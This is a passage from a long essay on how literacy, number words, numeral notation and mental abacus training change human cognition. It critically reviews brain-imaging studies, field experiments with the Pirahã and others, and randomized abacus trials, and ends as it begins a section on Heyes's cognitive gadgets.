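*How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues, 2010) reports brain scans of 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil. Ten were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned at school as children. The late readers had not been to school as children, so the researchers could separate the effects of reading from those of schooling, which most earlier imaging studies had not done.

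In people who could read, the word area responded much more strongly to strings of letters. Late readers showed most of this increase, and reading skill beyond a modest level did not add to it. Written sentences also activated nearly all of the left-hemisphere network that handles spoken language.

Reading also affected the brain's response to speech. An area that helps to encode speech sounds responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in readers as in illiterate people. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that this area is responsible for the better handling of phonemes that Morais had found. When participants had to decide whether something they heard was a real word, the word area became active in readers, as if they were recalling the spelling, but not in illiterate participants.

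Nearly all of these changes appeared in people who had learned to read as adults, so the adult brain can still make them. But the study had only ten illiterate participants. It also compared different people at one point in time, and those people may have differed in other ways that the researchers did not measure.

A stronger design is to scan people's brains before and after teaching them to read. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017) did this in two villages near Lucknow in northern India for *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*. A teacher spent six months teaching 21 Hindi-speaking adults to read, while nine others from the same community had no lessons. The taught group's average score on a letter test rose from about 10 to 34, and the average number of words they could read rose from fewer than one to seven. The untaught group did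 not improve.

The researchers scanned people at rest and measured which parts of the brain became active together. In the taught group, activity in the visual cortex became more closely coordinated with activity in two structures deep in the brain that help direct eye movements and attention. Nobody had previously shown that learning to read affects areas so early in the visual pathway.

This is better evidence that the lessons caused the change, but it has weaknesses that Skeide and colleagues partly acknowledge. The untaught group did nothing in place of the lessons, so six months of practice with any set of intricate symbols might have had the same effect. Because people dropped out or had unusable scans, the final analysis also left out 14 of the 23 people in the untaught group and 7 of the 28 in the taught group. With so few left, the size of the effect is uncertain.

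In *The balance between stability and plasticity of the visual word form area in dyslexia*, Mitchell, Yablonski and colleagues (2026) scanned 44 dyslexic children, aged 7 to 13 at the start, up to five times over a year in which they took a course of reading instruction. Before the course, the researchers could find the part of the word area that responds to the shapes of words in 65% of dyslexic children and 96% of typical readers. On average, it was less than a third as large in the dyslexic children. The area grew as their reading improved, but a year later the dyslexic children had not caught up with typical readers.

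It is unclear how much of this growth the instruction caused. Among 19 dyslexic children who did not take the course, the estimated odds of finding a word area rose at nearly the same rate, though with so few children this may be noise.

Learning to read does not necessarily give people more neurons. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* describes a comparison of donated brains from men with at most four years of school and men with at least eight. The two groups did not differ in the number of neurons in part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

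### Does reading take space from faces?

Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed the neuronal recycling hypothesis to explain how people can read. Since no brain circuit evolved for reading, learning to read has to reuse circuits that are, in a phrase quoted in *A cultural side effect*, "sufficiently close to the required function and sufficiently plastic". Circuits for recognizing objects and faces are good candidates, but their older functions might suffer if reading takes over some of this tissue.

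Dehaene and colleagues found some evidence of such a loss. At the site of the word area, faces produced a stronger response in illiterate adults than in readers of similar social background. The difference was small and appeared mainly in readers who had learned as children. The spots that responded most to faces were unaffected.

Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, looked for the same loss in a larger group and did not find it. They scanned more than ninety adults in northern India, who ranged from those who could not read to skilled readers. The areas that respond to faces, houses and tools were no smaller in readers and were in the same places. Responses to text and faces were more alike in readers, which suggests that the two share brain tissue.

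Studies that follow children suggest a different kind of competition. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school. As *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* explains, the word area grew in tissue that had previously had only weak preferences, and none for faces. The researchers revised their hypothesis and now think that words stop the face areas in the left hemisphere from expanding, so that face recognition comes to rely more on the right. On this account, words take up space that the face areas would have grown into later, which could explain why Dehaene saw the effect mainly in people who learned to read as children. This account is harder to reconcile with the Indian results.

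In a randomized trial, Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024, *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*) taught five-year-olds either letters or spoken-language skills for two weeks. Among those who learned letters, children whose response to words increased also tended to respond more to faces, the opposite of a trade-off between the two. But two weeks was too short for a clear preference for words to develop, so words and faces could still compete later.

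There is little sign that learning to read makes people worse at recognizing things. *Does neuronal recycling result in destructive competition?* tested 97 people from the same social background and found that those who could read were better at recognizing objects, even after adjusting for cognitive ability and familiarity with tests. Learning to read does change how people look at things. For example, readers have to tell "b" from "d", and Huettig and Mishra report that illiterate adults find it harder than readers to tell mirror images apart.

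### What readers keep and what they pass on

These changes persist when people aren't reading, and some of them affect how people hear speech and see objects. Huettig and Mishra argue that they also shape thinking in general. In one of their experiments, people listened to a sentence about a door while looking at pictures. Skilled readers looked at the door well before they heard the word, while poor readers looked more than a second later. Schooling may explain part of this difference, since in a similar experiment the skilled readers had spent an average of 15 years at school and the poor readers two. Even if reading explains all of it, the gain is in following speech. The scans measured responses to words, sounds and pictures, so they are not evidence of better reasoning. Vai people who learned a script without going to school showed no general advantage on reasoning tests.

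Yudkowsky points out that nobody can copy a parent's knowledge into a child. This applies to reading, which takes years to teach. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most children in low- and middle-income countries do not learn to read. Books and teaching methods can improve from one generation to the next, but each new reader still has to build a word area in the brain from scratch.

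## Number words, numerals and algebra: how notation changes what can be calculated

Readers keep some of what print has taught them after they close the book. It is harder to judge how much tools help people with numbers, because one of the main tools, the number word, is already in people's heads. To find out what number words add, researchers have looked for people who have none.

### Matching without counting

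The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers, not even "one". Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, showed this by setting out spools of thread and asking how many there were. As the number rose from one to ten, people called one spool *hói*, then switched to *hoí* and *baágiso*. But when the number fell from ten to one, some of them said *hói* for six spools, so the word probably means something like "few" or "fewer" rather than "one".

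The researchers also gave matching tasks to 14 adults, most of those in one village. An experimenter presented some spools, and the participant had to put down the same number of balloons in a line.

| How the spools appeared | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line, parallel to the balloons | 54 of 56 |
| The same, but in uneven clusters | 50 of 56 |
| Line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
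| Line, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

The near-perfect score in the first task is evidence against the claim that people without number words have no idea of exact quantity. The Pirahã evidently knew that one balloon too many was wrong. An earlier study by Peter Gordon found errors even in this task, but he used batteries on an uneven surface, and Frank and colleagues suspect that the batteries rolled. Still, a person can succeed without knowing the total by putting one balloon next to each spool.

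In the last three tasks people seem to have estimated. Their errors grew with the number of spools, and for eight spools a typical answer was off by one or two. Forgetting can't fully explain these errors, because the line pointing away stayed in full view. To match it exactly, people had to keep track of which spools they had already dealt with, or carry the total from one line to the other. A word like "eight" lets people carry the total with very little effort. It also works across the senses, since someone can count knocks and then put out that many balloons. This is why Frank and colleagues call number words a cognitive technology.

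Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* reports that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene did not believe these results and that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke raised possible biases in the experiment. The Pirahã also differ in many ways besides vocabulary from people who count. Comparing speakers of the same language avoids much of this problem. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) describes such a study among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, some of whom can count only to about 20 while others reach 40 or more. On the harder matching tasks, those who could count only to about 20 appeared to switch from exact answers to estimates once the quantity passed their own highest count. People who count higher may also have had more schooling, but schooling alone would not obviously explain why the switch came at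 that point.

da Silva Sinha and colleagues themselves tested twelve speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with exactly twenty number words. The expression for ten means "our hands are complete" and the one for twenty "our feet are complete". After hearing up to 20 knocks in random order of difficulty, speakers put out the right number of blocks 87.5% of the time, against 93% for speakers of Brazilian Portuguese. While counting, they looked at their hands and then at their feet.

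Children in northern Australia whose languages lack words for large exact numbers did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne, according to *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*. The northern children relied on spatial strategies that the Melbourne children rarely used.

Experimenters can't remove an adult's knowledge of number words, but they can keep the adult from using it. Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), in *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, found that English speakers who were prevented from counting matched quantities much as the Pirahã do. A lifetime of counting had apparently not sharpened their ability to judge quantities without it.

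The form of number words also matters, though probably less than having them. Mandarin speakers call 11 "ten one" and 21 "two ten one", while English-speaking children must learn "eleven" and "twelve" as separate items. *The cognitive processing of numerical bases* (Göbel, Inglis and Bahnmueller, 2025) reviews a comparison of children aged three to five, in which the two groups counted equally well up to ten but the Mandarin speakers counted better beyond ten. However, Chinese and American children also differ in many other ways, including how adults teach them to count. Another study compared Chinese-speaking children within a single school system. Those who learned numbers in Chinese rather than English did better at counting backwards and on a test of numerical skill, but not at counting forwards or understanding place value.

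### One multiplication in two notations

Written numerals let people calculate with numbers too large to keep track of by counting. How much they help depends on the system. Here is 47 × 36 in the usual one:

```
     47
   × 36
   ----
    282     (47 × 6)
   1410     (47 × 30)
   ----
   1692
```

To multiply 47 by 36 on paper, a person starts with six sevens, which are 42, then writes 2 and carries 4. Six fours are 24, and the carried 4 makes 28. The second line works the same way with 3 × 7 and 3 × 4, but starts one place to the left. The person then adds the columns. This takes four single-digit multiplications. To do any such problem, a person must have memorized 36 products, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and the sums of single digits. The paper holds the two partial results and keeps tens under tens, so the person has to remember only the current carry.

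In Roman numerals the problem is XXXXVII × XXXVI, if we write 40 in the older way as XXXX. One can multiply the first number by each symbol of the second:

| Multiply XXXXVII by | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|
| X | CCCCLXX | 470 |
| X | CCCCLXX | 470 |
| X | CCCCLXX | 470 |
| V | LLLLXXVVV | 235 |
| I | XXXXVII | 47 |

Together the results contain twelve Cs, seven Ls, twelve Xs, four Vs and two Is. Exchanging two Vs for an X, five Xs for an L, two Ls for a C and so on takes twelve steps and leaves MDCLXXXXII, which is 1,692.

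The Roman method requires very little memorization. Apart from multiplying by I, which changes nothing, it uses only three products: V × V is XXV, V × X is L, and X × X is C. Nothing is carried, and the order of the symbols doesn't matter until the end. But it takes 35 small multiplications instead of four, and 37 written symbols instead of seven digits. The philosopher Dirk Schlimm and the psychologist Hansjörg Neth found the same trade-off in 2008, when they programmed computer models to add and multiply in both systems. Roman arithmetic needed fewer memorized facts but many more steps on paper. Lengnink and Schlimm (2010) write in *Learning and understanding numeral systems* that the Roman system has no limitations in principle for basic arithmetic.

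Zhang and Norman (1995), in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems*, explain such differences by asking which information is on the page and which the person must supply. Their earlier *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems* (1993) divides the multiplication of two terms, such as 40 × 30, into five steps:

1. Find the power of ten in each term (one and one).
2. Add the powers (two).
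3. Find the value of each digit (4 and 3).
4. Multiply the values (12).
5. Attach the power to the product (12 hundreds, or 1,200).

In our numerals, position shows the power of ten, so a person can do steps 1, 2 and 5 by looking at where the digits stand, but steps 3 and 4 depend on memory. The ancient Greeks wrote 40 as the single letter μ and 30 as λ. The shape of μ doesn't separate the "four" from the "tens", so a Greek had to do all five steps mentally. Zhang and Norman conclude that our system is more efficient for multiplication.

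This analysis identifies where information is held, but it does not measure how fast anyone calculates. It also shows a weakness in our own numerals, which is that the shape of a digit gives no clue to its value. As Kramer (2022) points out in *Iconic Mathematics*, nothing in "3 + 4" suggests 7. The Egyptians repeated a sign as many times as they needed, which put the information for step 3 on the page. Place value is more compact and handles powers better, but it requires a multiplication table that children spend years learning.

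### What people actually calculated with

The comparison is historically flawed because the Romans did not do written sums. Stephen Chrisomalis, an anthropologist who studies numerals, told Grace East that they calculated with pebbles on a board and used numerals to write down the result. The board suited the numerals well. World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math* describes a later version, on which two counters on the tens line and one in the fifties space make 70, or LXX. The twelve exchanges above are moves on such a board, so nobody has to write 37 symbols.

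Chrisomalis attributes Europeans' switch from Roman numerals, between about 1400 and 1600, to the growth of commerce, schooling, printing and literacy. He rejects the usual explanation that Roman numerals were bad for arithmetic. He knows of nobody in western Europe who complained in writing about their inefficiency before the late 17th century, long after the change. In the Endless Knot Podcast's *Reckonings, with Stephen Chrisomalis*, he compares the assumption that the better numerals must have won to explaining the fall of bell-bottom jeans by a defect in the jeans.

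The lack of complaints in the sources is good evidence that people did not drop Roman numerals out of frustration, but the design of the numerals may still have made a difference. Chrisomalis notes that written calculation leaves a record of the working, which a teacher or supervisor can check for errors, whereas a counting board shows only the current position of the counters. Once merchants and schools wanted that record, perhaps because of social change, they needed numerals that let the working fit on a page, and place-value numerals were well suited to this.

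### Letters and the attention they free

The philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead made the best-known case for notation in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911). He argued that a good notation relieves the brain of unnecessary work, which frees it for harder problems and "in effect increases the mental power of the race". He thought that civilization advances as people learn to perform more operations without thinking about them. One of his examples was that dividing whole numbers had once taxed the best mathematicians, but this looks doubtful because clerks could divide with counters. Algebra is a better example, because its symbols replaced long instructions in words.

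In the ninth century the mathematician al-Khwarizmi stated problems entirely in words: a square and ten of its roots equal thirty-nine. His solution was a recipe. Halve the number of roots to get 5, multiply that by itself to get 25, add 39 to get 64, take the square root, 8, and subtract 5. The answer is 3. We would write the problem as *x*² + 10*x* = 39. In 1591 François Viète began to use letters for the known numbers as well as the unknown ones, which makes it possible to state the recipe once for every problem of the form *x*² + *bx* = *c*:

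*x* = √((*b*/2)² + *c*) − *b*/2

A reader can see from this line how the answer depends on *b* and *c*, and can put the whole expression into another equation. That is very hard to do with a paragraph of instructions.

Gottfried Leibniz's notation for calculus can make results easier to guess. He wrote the rate at which *y* changes with *x* as d*y*/d*x*. If *z* depends on *y*, and *y* on *x*, then d*z*/d*x* = d*z*/d*y* × d*y*/d*x*, which looks like cancelling d*y* in ordinary fractions. Isaac Newton marked rates of change with dots, which don't show this resemblance. British mathematicians mostly kept the dots through the 18th century and fell behind their colleagues on the Continent. The dots may have contributed to this, but so may British mathematicians' isolation from new work abroad. In 1812 Charles Babbage and other Cambridge students founded a society to promote Leibniz's notation.

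The layout of information can change how much work it takes to use. "Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words" (1987), by Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon, compares what a program has to do to solve a problem about ropes and pulleys from a list of sentences and from a diagram. After each inference, a program working from sentences must search the list for whatever mentions the next rope. In the diagram, that rope is attached to the pulley the program has just dealt with, so it needs much less searching, even though both versions contain the same information. Larkin and Simon wrote "sometimes" because a diagram is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

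Equations work partly like diagrams. In 2007 David Landy and Robert Goldstone asked people whether equations were valid while varying details that have no mathematical meaning, such as spacing. Take this one:

a+b × c+d  =  c+d × a+b

Multiplication comes first under the rules, so the two sides are generally not equal, but the spacing makes it look as if the two sums are multiplied, which would make the sides equal. People made more mistakes when the visual grouping conflicted with the rules, even though they knew the rules. In a later experiment, people solved simple equations against a moving background, and did better when it moved in the same direction that they had to move a number across the equals sign. They seem to have been imagining picking up the terms and moving them. Practice with algebra evidently trains the eye, as practice with print does, so people can do routine steps without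 reasoning about each one.

Kenneth Iverson, who designed the programming language APL, took up Whitehead's argument in his 1979 Turing Award lecture, "Notation as a Tool of Thought". He wanted a notation that is easy to write, hides detail and suggests new ideas. In APL, `⍳5` produces the numbers from 1 to 5, and `+/⍳5` adds them to make 15. A reader who has seen this can guess that `×/⍳5` multiplies them to make 120, and see that two operations with different names in school follow the same pattern. Iverson also valued being able to run such expressions on a computer, which requires their rules to be unambiguous, as formal proof languages do for whole arguments.

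People can still use some written methods without paper. Chrisomalis describes people who work out 128 + 72 by writing the digits in the air with a finger, though they still have to remember the intermediate results. Landy and Goldstone found habits closely tied to how equations look, which gives little reason to expect that learning notation improves unrelated skills.

### Notation that led to more notation

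The case for feedback is much stronger, because mathematicians used existing notation to invent more. Parkinson-Coombs and Núñez (2025), in *What is the point of a base system?*, trace this in the history of decimal fractions. A general method for these fractions appeared more than three centuries after al-Khwarizmi introduced the digits to the Arabic world around 820, even though it looks like a trivial extension of whole numbers, where each place is already worth a tenth of the one before. In 952, al-Uqlidisi used decimal fractions only for a few tasks such as repeated halving. Al-Samaw'al developed the general method around 1150, while looking for ever closer approximations to roots. He already had a table for algebraic expressions, with places for the powers of an unknown quantity, and he reused it with powers of ten.

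In Europe, too, decimal fractions came long after the digits, which Leonardo of Pisa explained in 1202. Nobody there published a systematic treatment of decimal fractions until Simon Stevin did in 1585. Stevin wrote 32.57 as 32(0)5(1)7(2), with circles around the numbers shown here in brackets. He took the circles from Rafael Bombelli and also used them for powers in algebra, where 2(2)+3(1) meant 2*x*² + 3*x*.

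Exponent notation then led to new kinds of exponents. Newton explained in a letter of 1676 that since algebraists write *a*² and *a*³ for *aa* and *aaa*, he would write *a*^(1/2) for the square root of *a*. Multiplying *a* by itself half a time makes no sense, but the notation made it natural to ask what half a power could be, and the rule that exponents add when powers are multiplied shows that it is the square root.

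According to Parkinson-Coombs and Núñez, decimals became popular only with John Napier's logarithms in the early 17th century. A logarithm is the power to which one must raise a fixed number, such as ten, to get a given number. To multiply 47 by 36, one looks up their logarithms in a table, 1.67210 and 1.55630, adds them to get 3.22840, and then finds the number with that logarithm, which is 1,692. This saves little work with two-digit numbers, but astronomers routinely multiplied much longer ones. Pierre-Simon Laplace said that logarithms had "doubled the life of the astronomer".

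Taken literally, that is a gain of 100%. But the feedback factor *k* depends on how much of the gain went into the next improvement, and astronomers mostly spent the time they saved on astronomy. Some of the gain did feed back indirectly, because problems about the planets gave mathematicians reasons to develop new methods. Nobody has measured the total feedback. Kramer observes, though, that professional mathematicians rarely work on the notation they use, which suggests that only a small share of the effort saved by notation goes into improving it.

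Further gains also shrink as calculation gets faster. Suppose an astronomer spends 60 hours of every 100 on calculation, and logarithms cut this to 10. The same work now takes 50 hours, so output doubles. If a later method eliminates calculation altogether, the work still takes 40 hours, and output rises by only a quarter. Any notation that speeds up one part of the work runs into the same limit unless it also helps with the rest, such as observing the sky or deciding what to calculate. Algebra helped with more than calculation, because it let people state and compare problems they could barely have expressed in words.

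Each round was also slow. Almost four centuries passed between Leonardo's book and Stevin's. Even a good notation is of little use until other people can read it. The decimal point soon replaced Stevin's circles, but first Europeans wrote 32.57 in about a dozen competing ways, one of which used Roman numerals to mark the decimal places.

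## Mental abacus: a tool that moves inside the head

Children who train on an abacus for long enough can calculate without it by picturing its beads and reading the running total off the picture. Psychologists call this technique mental abacus. It makes intermediate results easier to remember than when doing written sums in the air with a finger. Mental abacus is a good test of whether a tool can improve an unaided mind, because ordinary schools can teach it and researchers have been able to run randomized trials.

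### Adding 47 and 36 with beads

Most trainees learn on the soroban, the Japanese abacus, which has one column for each decimal place. A beam runs across the columns. Each column has one bead above the beam, worth five, and four below it, worth one each. A bead counts only when pushed against the beam. To enter 47, the user pushes up the four lower beads in the tens column, and in the ones column pulls down the upper bead and pushes up two lower ones.

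To add 36, the person starts with the three tens. All four lower beads in the tens column are already up, so there aren't three left to push up. The person pulls down the upper bead to add five, then lowers two of the lower beads to take away two. The column now holds 7.

The person then adds the six ones. The ones column shows 7 and can't show 13, so the person adds ten by pushing up one bead in the tens column, then subtracts four from the ones column. Only two lower beads are up in the ones column, so subtracting four means releasing the upper bead and pushing up one more lower bead (minus 5, plus 1).

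| Step | Tens column | Ones column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter 47 | 4 lower beads | upper bead and 2 lower | 47 |
| Add 3 tens as 5 − 2 | upper bead and 2 lower | upper bead and 2 lower | 77 |
| Add 6 ones as 10 − 4 | upper bead and 3 lower | 3 lower beads | 83 |

The person needs to know only the pairs that make five (1 and 4, 2 and 3) and the pairs that make ten (1 and 9, 2 and 8, and so on). These seven pairs replace the table of single-digit sums, such as 7 + 6 = 13, that written addition requires, and the beads keep the running total.

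### Putting the device away

*Abacus training is linked to better math and memory skills* (Petrova, 2026) describes how trainees stop using a physical abacus. Once they are fluent with real beads, they imagine the abacus and move their fingers in the air as if it were there. Eventually they stop moving their fingers and rely on the image.

If mental abacus users really calculate with pictured beads, talking should disturb them less than it disturbs other people, who do sums partly in words. The psychologist Giyoo Hatano and colleagues asked experts to answer questions while adding ten numbers of three to five digits. Simple questions about other subjects neither slowed the experts nor caused more errors, but they found mathematical questions very hard to answer (Li, Chen and Huang, 2016, *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans*). Michael Frank and David Barner compared mental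 abacus users with untrained college students. Speaking badly disrupted the students' arithmetic. The abacus users had more trouble when they had to do something else with their hands, presumably because the finger movements they had learned on real beads were still part of how they calculated.

An abacus with many columns contains far more beads than anyone can keep in mind at once. In *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012), Frank and Barner studied children in India and concluded that they store each column as a separate object in visual memory. Users seem to manage only three or four columns at a time, which is about as many objects as people can usually hold in visual memory. James Stigler had found the same limit in 1984. The soroban's design helps because a user never has to take in more than four lower beads in a column. Li and colleagues say experts can calculate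 with numbers of ten digits or more, so the best experts must either hold more than three or four columns or work through a number in pieces.

Brain scans fit this account. When adults remembered digits, abacus experts showed more activity in areas that support visual and spatial memory, while other people showed more in language areas. When calculating, experts also relied more on areas at the front and top of the right hemisphere that people use to imagine objects in space.

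Hatano's group also tested three national champions in mental calculation. The champions could repeat much longer strings of digits than other people, but they were no better with letters or the names of fruit. Visual tasks interfered with their memory for digits, while verbal tasks interfered with their memory for letters. An abacus can display digits but not letters, so the champions had apparently found a better way to store digits without acquiring a larger memory.

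These experiments are good evidence of how experts calculate but poor evidence of what training does, because people with unusually strong visual memory may be more likely to take up the abacus and stay with it.

### Three years in Vadodara

*Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (Barner, Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) compares two explanations of expertise in mental abacus. Under "cognitive transfer", practice with imagined beads may enlarge spatial working memory, which people use to remember for a few seconds where things are. Under "cognitive moderation", practice may teach children to use their spatial working memory without enlarging it, so those who start with more would gain more.

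They enrolled 204 children, aged five to seven, at a charitable school in Vadodara, India, where most families earned less than $2,000 a year. They randomly assigned 100 children to learn the abacus for three hours a week and the other 104 to spend the same time on extra mathematics from a standard textbook series, which included practice in fast mental calculation. Both groups kept their ordinary mathematics lessons. The abacus lessons focused mainly on the physical device in the first year and more on the mental technique later. They tested the children before the lessons began and at the end of each of the three years.

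The table shows the differences at the end of the third year. A positive *d* means that the abacus group did better, and the 95% interval is a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Test | *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| Place value | 0.28 | 0.00 to 0.57 |
| Standardized calculation test | 0.24 | −0.05 to 0.52 |
| Standardized test of arithmetic fluency | 0.13 | −0.15 to 0.42 |
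| Verbal working memory | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Spatial working memory | 0.05 | −0.24 to 0.34 |
| Mental rotation of shapes and letters | −0.06 | −0.34 to 0.23 |
| Raven's matrices (reasoning about patterns) | −0.14 | −0.43 to 0.15 |

The abacus group did much better at arithmetic but showed no sign of a lasting gain in spatial memory or reasoning. It also gained an advantage in verbal memory in the first year, but most children were then still using a physical abacus, so Barner and colleagues doubt that the mental technique was responsible.

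The figure of 0.60 probably overstates the effect of the training. Although the researchers had assigned the children at random, the abacus group happened to start out significantly better on two of the four mathematics tests, including arithmetic. The test statistic they report for the initial difference in arithmetic corresponds to a *d* of about 0.4, so a good part of the final difference existed before the training. The researchers therefore compared how fast each group improved from its own starting point. The abacus group improved faster on the arithmetic test and the standardized calculation test, but not on place value or fluency.

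Barner and colleagues call this "unhappy randomization" and interpret it in two ways. If the early lead was partly luck, it would have made a real effect harder to detect. If the abacus group was actually better at mathematics, it might have kept learning faster even without the abacus training, and the statistical adjustment would not correct for that. They advise caution about the size of the gain until someone repeats the trial.

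The lessons also differed in content, since abacus lessons consist largely of calculation, while the textbook lessons spent part of the time on concepts. Barner and colleagues acknowledge that an equally intensive course of ordinary arithmetic might have worked just as well. Enthusiasm for a new method is a less likely explanation, since the two groups reported similar anxiety about mathematics and similar beliefs about whether intelligence can grow.

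The children's starting abilities support the second explanation of expertise. The researchers divided the children into halves by their spatial memory before training. The weaker half could remember about 1.9 positions on average and the stronger half about 3.7. In the stronger half, children who learned the abacus improved faster at arithmetic than those who had extra mathematics, but in the weaker half the abacus made no difference. The researchers ran this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the trial itself. The result makes sense, though, because a child who can hold only two positions in mind will struggle to picture even two columns. *Long-term abacus training gains in children are predicted by medial temporal lobe* (2024) also found that some children were better equipped to benefit than others, based on the anatomy and connections of a brain region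 important for memory.

### One year in an American school

Barner and Frank then tried the method in a large public school in the north-eastern United States. *A One-Year Classroom-Randomized Trial of Mental Abacus Instruction* (Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned whole classes of first- and second-graders either to their usual mathematics or to a timetable in which abacus lessons replaced three of the five weekly periods. The trial had results from 164 children.

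After a year, the abacus classes had no significant advantage in calculation, reasoning or spatial memory. Their understanding of place value seemed to have improved slightly more, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. They had also not fallen behind, despite having fewer ordinary lessons.

This is weak evidence about mental abacus as experts practise it, because few of the children got that far. Only 21% of the first-graders could accurately read a multi-digit number off an abacus at the end of the year. The second-graders did better, but one year was only enough to learn the basics. The trial is more useful for checking a claim commonly made by developers of commercial courses, that the abacus improves memory and attention in general. Barner and colleagues concluded that it is "not a tool for making children 'smarter'".

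### Gains in memory reported from China

Several studies do report that abacus training improves memory. Some of them tested it with digits, which is a problem because a trained child can remember digits as beads. The American trial's report describes a study of 36 adults, half of whom practised for 90 minutes a day over 20 days. Those who practised ended up better than the others at remembering digits but not letters, much like Hatano's champions. *Visuospatial working memory of abacus trained and untrained children* (Ansah, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) compared children at schools in Ghana with and without abacus lessons over four months. The effect was 0.57 for remembering digits, 0.13 on a version of Raven's matrices and 0.03 for crossing out target letters. The paper describes the overall result as an improvement in visuospatial memory, but nearly all of it came from the digits.

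The longer Chinese studies are harder to dismiss. *Training on Abacus-Based Mental Calculation Enhances Visuospatial Working Memory in Children* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) followed 144 children for five school years. One group had two hours of abacus lessons a week, while the other spent the time on activities such as conventional calculation and reading. At the end, the abacus group did better on arithmetic and on a test of visual and spatial memory, but not on Raven's matrices. The researchers considered the transfer "quite limited" for so much training.

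In 2026 Fan Liu and colleagues compared 441 children in grades one to five at three schools in Qiqihar. Half were in classes that had two hours of abacus lessons a week. According to Petrova, the children who took abacus lessons were better at arithmetic in every grade, even the first-graders, who had been learning for only three months. They also did better on tests of short-term memory and attention, but mainly in the fourth and fifth grades. If general benefits take four or five years to appear, the trial in Vadodara may have stopped too soon to find them.

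Liu and colleagues compared whole classes in which either every child had abacus lessons or none did. One advantage over studying experts is that keen or gifted children did not choose the abacus for themselves. But children in the same class share a teacher, and an unusually good teacher may raise the whole class's scores with or without an abacus. The 441 children therefore provide much less evidence about the method than they would if researchers had assigned each child individually.

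The lack of baseline memory tests is a more serious weakness. Liu and colleagues gave no baseline tests at all, and Geng and colleagues gave only Raven's matrices before training. Without a memory baseline, nobody can tell whether training improved the children's memories or their memories were already better. The same problem could have distorted the arithmetic results in Vadodara, where researchers would have credited the abacus with the full 0.60 if they had tested the children only at the end. Liu's comparison also used different children in each grade, so the older ones may have had better memories for reasons unrelated to their extra years of practice.

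The abacus-trained children in these Chinese schools therefore had better memories than their untrained peers, and the training is a plausible reason, but the studies can't establish how much of the difference it caused. The Vadodara study doesn't rule out a benefit, since its interval for spatial memory extends to 0.34. A modest gain that takes five years to develop would be consistent with all these results. It would also be fairly near transfer, because remembering the positions of beads uses spatial memory.

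Some accounts of this research claim much more than it shows. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dedifferentiation and Transfer in Executive Function and Math Ability*, tested 142 children after five years of lessons. The abacus group did better at mathematics and at executive function, which covers holding information in mind, resisting impulses and switching between rules. The two abilities were also more strongly correlated in that group (0.86, against 0.48 in the other). Zhejiang University's *Arithmetic skills may “remold” the brain, ZJU scientists find* (2025) presented this as evidence that abacus training can "fundamentally reshape" how children's brains work. But Xu and colleagues had no mathematics scores from before the training, and relied on matching the groups for age, sex and IQ. The stronger correlation could also mean that the trained children used the same visual method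 on both kinds of test.

Wang (2020), in *A Review of the Effects of Abacus Training on Cognitive Functions*, takes a more favourable view of the literature and sees potential for abacus training to improve working memory as well as mathematics. Findings on reasoning also differ. Li and colleagues cite a large study in Sudan in which children's scores on Raven's matrices rose after 34 weeks of abacus lessons. Neither side has had much independent confirmation, because Feiyan Chen of Zhejiang University took part in all three long Chinese studies, and Barner and Frank took part in both randomized trials.

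### An abacus that a stroke can take away

The gain in arithmetic does not require a physical abacus. Li and colleagues describe a woman who trained for three years as a child and went on using a mental abacus in everyday life. At 57 she had a stroke in the right hemisphere. Two months later she could no longer use the technique to remember digits, because the image of the abacus kept breaking up. After six months she still found it hard to picture one. She lost her abacus through brain damage, not by mislaying it as Otto might his notebook. Even Adams and Aizawa, who would not count the notebook as part of Otto's mind, would have little reason to exclude an abacus that existed only as a mental image.

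So a tool can become part of unaided thought, and Chollet's critics can't assume that tools improve only a person's surroundings. The Vadodara children did learn a method of calculating with their spatial memory, but they finished with about the same spatial memory as their schoolmates.

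## Mental skills inherited through culture: cognitive gadgets and the collective brain

People have to learn to calculate on an imagined abacus. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks they also learn much more basic abilities from others, including imitation and working out what someone else is thinking. If she is right, culture was improving the mind long before anyone could write. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna focus more on the group. They argue that a population becomes more inventive when more people learn from one another, even if the individuals themselves don't change.

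### Heyes's case for learned mechanisms

Most psychologists accept that culture supplies the contents of the mind, such as beliefs and skills. Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, argues that it also supplies some of the mechanisms that process those contents. She compares the contents to grain and the mechanisms to mills, and calls the culturally inherited mechanisms "cognitive gadgets". Reading is her model case, because it depends on specialized brain mechanisms that children acquire only through teaching. She also counts abacus calculation as a cognitive gadget.

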